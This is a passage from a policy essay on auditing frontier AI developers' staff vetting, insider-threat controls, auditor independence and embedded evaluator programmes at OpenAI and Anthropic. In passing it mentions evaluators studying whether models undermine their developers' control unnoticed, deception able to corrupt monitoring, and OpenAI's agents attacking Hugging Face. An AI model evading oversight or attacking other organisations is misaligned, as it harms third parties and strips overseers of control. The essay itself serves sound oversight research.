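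People who promptly report their own honest mistakes should be safe from punishment. The aviation scheme gives pilots ten days to report and excludes deliberate violations, which seems a reasonable starting point. The audit should follow the same principle and count a breach that an employee reported and the company fixed as evidence that reporting works.

### Objections to auditing staff

Employment law limits how a developer can investigate its staff. Most leading developers have their headquarters in California. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the state's law on background reports requires an employer who hires an outside investigator to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that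 these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep such information and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the procedural rules for a few sensitive posts.

The government route would protect sources, but it would leave the employee unable to correct a mistake, such as being blamed for the debts of someone with the same name. A cleared reviewer outside the company should at least hear appeals. The audit raises a smaller privacy problem, because the auditor mostly needs to see who carried out a check, when, and whether anyone followed up a concern, and rarely needs personal details such as those of a divorce.

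Suspecting people because of their nationality is a more serious danger. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

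Nationality is also a very poor test. Suppose 1,400 of the developer's 2,000 staff come from abroad and four of the 2,000 plan to misuse their access. Even if all four were foreign, a rule against foreigners would exclude 1,396 innocent people to stop them. It would also miss any American who sold secrets for money.

Just Security proposes to judge people by their contacts and conduct, with more scrutiny for more dangerous access. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and of official lists, while people who could move raw weights would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. American rules on defence exports similarly direct companies to look for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there or continuing contact with their agents or nationals. Judging people this way is much fairer than a ban, but an engineer who phones her parents in China every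 week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The auditor should therefore read every case in which someone lost access or failed vetting, and check whether the developer treated similar conduct alike whatever the person's origin. An audit can't change the export laws that keep some people out of certain jobs, such as trying to draw weapons information from a model in tests.

Vetting can also discourage people from speaking freely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include publication reviews, social media policies and a duty to report relationships at the higher security levels. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may worry that her posts will end up in her reliability file. The auditor can compare the people who lost access with those who criticised the company or raised safety complaints, and ask for the evidence behind each loss of access that involves someone in both groups.

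The same fear could keep people away from doctors, as it did in the nuclear force, so a developer should not ask its operators for diagnoses. It can let anyone hand over a sensitive task for the day without giving a reason, and the auditor can check whether people do this and whether it affected their pay. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* suggests monitoring personnel or psychological data. Government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce gives some support for using personnel records, since conflicts at work often come before some insider crimes. But most people who have such conflicts never steal anything, and monitoring psychological data would probably discourage staff from speaking up more than it would help find thieves.

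The audit itself requires a modest amount of work. In the example, drills, interviews and preparation would take about 600 hours of operators' time, or 0.14 percent of the hours that 240 people work in a year. One auditor would need about three months for these checks, assuming two hours per file, three per drill and two per interview. Writing good scenarios would take additional time.

The controls that the audit tests can cost far more than the audit itself. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted broadly agreed that strong measures were useful and expensive, but disagreed over whether the benefits justified the lost productivity. The most extreme level includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. An audit can help a developer decide whether to adopt stronger measures by showing which cheaper controls people already follow.

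Some engineers would argue that technical limits make vetting secondary, and for model weights they are largely right. If the network is too slow to carry the weights out and every copy needs two approvals, one employee's character matters less. Thiergart and colleagues rely on double approval partly because private companies can't vet people well enough to stop sophisticated adversaries. Three of the audit's four questions also have nothing to do with vetting.

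Technical limits still depend on the people who configure them, approve exceptions and read the alarms. They also do little to protect research ideas, some of which an employee could explain in a half-hour phone call. The experts in the RAND study considered leaks through people, often due to carelessness, the most serious threat to such ideas.

### What does not carry over from the military

An AI developer has much less power over its staff than a commander has over a missile crew. Military doctors must tell the commander about relevant problems, and the 2014 reviewers wanted failure to speak up to be subject to military discipline. A company has no comparable right to medical information, and it can usually do no more than dismiss an uncooperative employee. It also lacks the government records used for security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited"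 and leave open whether adequate vetting requires the government. According to Just Security, a June 2026 presidential memorandum listed help with vetting as one form of assistance the government may give AI companies.

The audit should also cover departures, because civilian staff can resign. An engineer who finds the vetting questions intrusive can join a competitor within weeks and take years of knowledge along. If vetting is harsh, the people with the best offers elsewhere will leave first, and they may include some of the most careful operators. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a structured exit procedure even at their second-lowest level. The auditor can check how long accounts stayed open after the last day of each person with privileged access who left in the past year.

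Missile crews all do much the same job, so the same simulator session can test any of them. A developer's 240 operators may have a dozen different jobs that change every few months. Sixty drills spread over those jobs would give an auditor some evidence about the workforce as a whole but very little about, for example, the three people who manage encryption keys, so the auditor should test all three.

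An AI developer can withdraw an engineer's access to the weights for a month and still leave her plenty of useful research to do, whereas an Air Force launch officer who can't go on alert loses the main part of the job. This should make it easier at a developer than in the Air Force for managers to act on doubts about an operator's reliability, and for operators to admit their own.

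## Who should audit an AI developer, and what they should publish

Whether outsiders should believe that an AI developer's staff passed such an audit depends largely on who chose the auditor, what the developer let the auditor see and how much the auditor could publish.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal so far, which they call frontier AI auditing. Independent outsiders would use confidential information, shared by the developer under secure conditions, to check whether its safety and security claims are true and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI. He now heads AVERI, an institute for AI auditing that launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Several co-authors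 would benefit from a large market for audits because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, evaluators that could win much of the new work.

The auditors would look at misuse of AI, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would judge the company as a whole, because a finding about one part can be accurate and still mislead. For example, Anthropic's public models had filters against biological weapons, while contractors worked without them for eleven months. An auditor who tested only the public models could have correctly reported that the filters worked. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error.

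They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access and evidence | What auditors could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff, the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Now |
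| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | A partial view inside several systems, samples of training logs, records of incidents and decisions, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027 |
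| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

An assurance level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusions, not how safe the company is. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible, so a press release announcing an "AAL-2 audit" could mislead readers who take the number for a safety grade.

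Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For example, they would count a company as leading if, within the past year, it had produced a system less than three months behind the state of the art. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best today, and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that auditors can't yet reliably account for all of a developer's computing power, so they can't rule out a secret training run. The table's dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume heavy investment soon.

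An audit of staff needs little of this missing technology. Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, but they require a building pass and a random draw rather than new cryptography, so a developer could allow them now. This would be worthwhile because AAL-2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The launch officers at Malmstrom hid their cheating for two years, and an auditor who made those assumptions could easily have missed it.

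### Five possible auditors

| Auditor | Independence | Knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function | Reports to the board, but the developer pays it | Knows the company best | Potentially unrestricted and continuous |
| Firm that the developer hires | Wants the next contract | Can compare several companies | Whatever the contract allows |
| Auditor whom a third party assigns and pays | Strongest, if the developer has no veto | Has to learn the company first | Depends on a duty to cooperate |
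| Government inspector | Takes no fee, but faces political pressure | Strong on hostile states | Voluntary today, though a law could compel it |
| Embedded evaluator | Varies with the terms | Strong on AI models | Deep but narrow in the first pilots |

An internal audit function is a team that reports to a company's board rather than to the managers it audits. Gomez and colleagues describe the choices a developer would face in creating one. Its auditors could examine models, the systems around them (such as access controls, logs and the protection of weights) or governance, which includes who may override a rule. Findings about models go out of date fastest, and findings about governance slowest. The developer could employ the whole team, outsource it, or have its own chief audit executive bring in outside specialists. The team could audit yearly, half-yearly, quarterly or continuously, or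 do quick reviews as needed.

The team's access could range from policies and organisation charts, through internal reports and staff interviews, to logs and source code. Deeper access improves audits but increases the risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues argue that a chief audit executive with outside specialists offers a good balance, because the executive can decide how much each specialist sees.

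To assess staff reliability, the audit team would mostly need to examine systems and governance. It should probably monitor access logs continuously and review how managers handle exceptions at least every quarter. Developers release major models about every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits.

Brundage and colleagues are right that an internal team is not independent enough by itself. In the missile force, units' own assessments had described many of the problems before 2014, but many senior leaders didn't know what was in them. An AI developer's leaders could likewise be unaware of what an internal team had found, and outsiders would usually have no way of finding out.

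Developers have arranged most outside tests themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites experts to test its models, partly to confirm its own safety claims. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may soften a finding to keep future work or access. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that served only AI developers would struggle to stay below these limits, since even with six equal clients, each would provide 17 percent.

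An auditor's fee may not be its largest conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it from the inside, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture could lose much more than an audit fee by offending Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

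Having a third party assign and pay the auditor would remove most of these conflicts. This was part of the reforms that made pollution reports more honest in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the developer to pay auditors at AAL-3, and want progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. They also propose a non-profit body to accredit and discipline auditors, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. American companies still choose their own auditors under that board, so the AI version would also need the power to assign them. It could choose a lead auditor at random from accredited firms with no conflict of interest, and pay the firm from a levy on all developers.

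The main difficulty is that few people are qualified, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Few evaluators of AI models can check a background investigation, and few security firms are familiar with training runs. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. Recent employees of the developer could work on narrow technical points but could not lead the audit.

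Government inspectors already test AI models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart as voluntary, and inspectors who need a company's consent can't make surprise visits.

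Governments also have mixed motives. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that the American and Chinese governments both expect to manage AI risks after the fact rather than hold development back. An inspector under such a government might face the same pressure as an Air Force team whose own command needed the wing to be ready.

On balance, the best lead auditor would be an outside firm that an accrediting body assigns and pays. The developer's internal auditors could give the firm records throughout the year, and a government body could receive the full report and require the developer to cooperate. Nobody yet runs such a scheme for AI, so the most independent audit available now would come from a non-profit that takes no money from the developer, chooses whom to interview and publishes a list of what the developer refused to show it.

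### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. He said they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly promised "employee-like access" too.

OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Both worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting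 its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The companies then negotiated over what future evaluators could publish. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still, on 5 October, seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. Its first embedded evaluator is Faculty, Accenture's AI business. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it redacts only confidential information.

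OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, so an auditor who interviews them will probably learn less.

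On 16 November, the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
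- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to assess OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make improvements.

OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that assessors would get access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems. That is deeper technical access than most outsiders have had. But Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised the whole programme for the same limitation in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read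 OpenAI's internal chat, and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves members of some teams and chooses which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism. The restriction on interviews is the most serious problem for an audit of staff. In the earlier example, 12 of 240 operators had seen an unreported breach and would admit it, so 40 random interviews had an 89 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the developer pre-approved 120 operators, including only one of the 12, the chance would drop to 33 percent.

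None of the four pilots covers how OpenAI vets its staff or controls their access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi adds that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The pilots may reveal a lot about the models, but none is clearly an AAL-2 audit, which requires interviews across departments and an examination of company practices.

### Auditors as insiders

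A good auditor of staff reliability learns which approvers are careless, which alarms nobody reads and how fast the security team reacts. This knowledge makes the auditor an insider and would be very useful to a thief. Anyone who obtains the auditor's notes has nearly the same advantage.

Hurel and colleagues studied this problem for RUSI, a British defence research institute, in three workshops, drawing on 39 experts. They list seven security risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities from its answers, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation. They rate each risk for six kinds of access, from asking the model questions to using the computers it runs on. Google supported the project. The study covers only evaluations of models by private organisations and researchers,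 so it doesn't exactly fit a staff audit or a government inspection.

The comparison still helps, because auditing staff doesn't require the most dangerous access. The auditor needs access lists, logs, personnel files and a room for interviews, but not the model weights. This makes theft or tampering much less likely. The remaining risks are mainly accidental exposure, stolen credentials and accounts that nobody closes.

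Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar precautions, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning on the assumption that a breach will happen. Brundage and colleagues would also split sensitive material between auditors and have them work on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. For the developer with 240 operators, this could mean that:

- two auditors read the logs, on the developer's devices and in its building
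- two others read the personnel files and conduct the interviews
- the lead auditor sees both sets of findings, but takes away only counts and conclusions
- every auditor passes the same vetting as staff in the high-harm group
- the developer closes the auditors' accounts on their last day, and the next audit checks that it did

An outside firm has to do the vetting, and the developer can only raise specific objections. OpenAI may screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a developer could also use them to keep out a critic. The auditor should therefore publish how many people the developer rejected and on which grounds.

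The developer also has to stay out of the tests. According to Reuters, the labs discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams. Such an escort might prevent a leak, but could also warn a colleague about an upcoming drill, and few people will report their manager with a company observer in the room. The escort should watch auditors use sensitive systems and stay out of interviews. Evaluators of AI models have faced a similar problem. MINT Research describes a confidential test in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, Google can't see the questions put to its model.

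Reuters' sources also described a proposal to stop evaluators from working inside two labs at once. This would protect trade secrets, but it would make good auditors even scarcer in such a small profession. The rule would worsen the shortage less if it applied to individual evaluators rather than their whole organisations.

### What the report should contain

The auditor should report a separate result for each critical function: access to weights, training runs, test environments, agent permissions, and logs and safeguards. A single grade could hide the function most likely to cause a disaster. But separate results are less precise. If the 240 operators are spread evenly over the five functions, and 12 of the 48 people in one function take a drill and all pass, up to nine people in that function could still be unable to do the task. The auditor should publish these numbers and test everyone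 in any function where a single mistake could lose a model.

The entry for one function might look like this. Everything in it is made up.

| Item | Public version | Kept for the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Result for access to weights | Failed. Approvers granted 2 of 30 requests that they should have refused, so the true rate could be as high as 20 percent | The teams and times of day involved |
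| Scope and refusals | All access grants, except on one cluster whose logs the developer withheld | Which cluster, and the developer's reason |
| Sample and notice | 30 requests over eight weeks, with no notice | The wording of the requests |
| Internal findings | The developer's own review in March found the same weakness | The review itself |
| Overdue corrections | One, 75 days late | What the developer still has to fix |
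| Public claim that "a second employee approves every request" | True for the requests checked, but misleading, because some approvers don't check what they approve | The evidence for this judgement |

At Minot, the public heard "satisfactory" while commanders told crews about "rot". The row on internal findings would have exposed that gap. To fill in the row, the auditor asks for every internal review, incident report and staff survey from the past year that covers the same function. If the developer refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. In this example, the auditor could not confirm any claim about the withheld cluster and should say so beside the result.

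Brundage and colleagues expect developers to have a chance to fix faults before publication. That is reasonable, but the audit report should still give the original result and the date of the repair. Otherwise a developer that fixed 20 serious faults during the audit would look the same as one that had none.

The terms at OpenAI would make some of this hard to publish. According to thezvi, Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule guards against gossip, but a developer has little reason to confirm that its managers ignored a breach. Auditors who interview staff should at least be free to publish counts, for example that six of 40 people described a serious breach that nobody had reported.

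### What each audience gets

The board and the regulator should both receive the full report, without the names of people who spoke in confidence. The board also needs to know which executive is responsible for each late correction so that it can act. The regulator should also be told of any findings about the chief executive or the board, and of any attempt to influence the audit, because directors may be tempted to withhold this information. The public report should include every result and every refusal, but no detail that would help someone gain unauthorized access.

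Some of this already happens. The complete findings of Transluce's audit of OpenAI go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. This arrangement is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, but OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its public report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing directly about these models, which may have the weakest safeguards.

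The main argument against publishing results is that attackers could use them to find weaknesses. The argument has some merit, since news that approvers accept requests without checking them would encourage someone to try an attack. The developer therefore needs time to fix the problem before publication. OpenAI has made this one of its principles for outside assessors, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

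The auditor should publish good and bad results after the same delay, because if only failures came out late, a delay would reveal a failure. Ninety days seems reasonable. When the audit ends, the auditor publishes the audit's scope and the date the results will appear. Before that date, the auditor rather than the developer tests whether each repair works. If a serious weakness remains, the auditor publishes the failure on time but leaves out how to exploit it.

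An attacker would learn a little from this, mostly about weaknesses that no longer exist. Customers, employees and legislators would learn much more, and the developer would have a deadline for fixing the weaknesses. Permanent secrecy, which the Pentagon chose for its inspection grades, removes that pressure. It also gives little protection against a hostile state that already has someone inside the company.

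Developers will still try to redact too much, since a trade secret and an embarrassing fact can appear in the same paragraph. Apollo's agreement is a good model here. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The auditor should also publish the number of redactions and the subject of each. If the two sides disagree, an independent mediator should decide, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for disputes over access.

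### Correcting a misleading assurance

A developer could publish an honest audit and still mislead people about it, for example by summarizing "passed four of five functions" as "independent auditors confirmed our security". The auditor knows best whether such a statement goes beyond the evidence, so the contract should let the auditor correct it publicly without the developer's permission.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this right essential. If OpenAI claimed that Apollo had approved something Apollo never examined, Apollo could use the right to say so.

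Corrections should be quick because people act on an assurance as soon as they hear it. The auditor could give the developer two working days to correct a false or misleading statement and then publish its own correction. If the developer has said that nobody can reach the weights without approval, and the auditor learns that someone can, the auditor should tell the board and the regulator within 24 hours and announce within five working days that the earlier finding no longer holds. The auditor can wait to explain why until the developer has closed the gap.

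Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker listing each company's auditor and latest results. Corrections should appear both there and wherever the original statement was published, because few people who read a reassuring press release will look elsewhere for a correction.

The board should be able to overrule executives who refuse to correct a statement. OpenAI's structure offers a basis for this. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that OpenAI's non-profit kept full control over safety and security decisions in the restructuring, and that state attorneys general secured commitments about those decisions. Transluce can already take disputes over access or redactions directly to the board's committee. Disputes over public statements could go there too, with a deadline of about a week.

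Regulators and courts are the last resort. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years. A regulator with the full report could act within days, but only if a law let it order a correction and fine a developer that refused.
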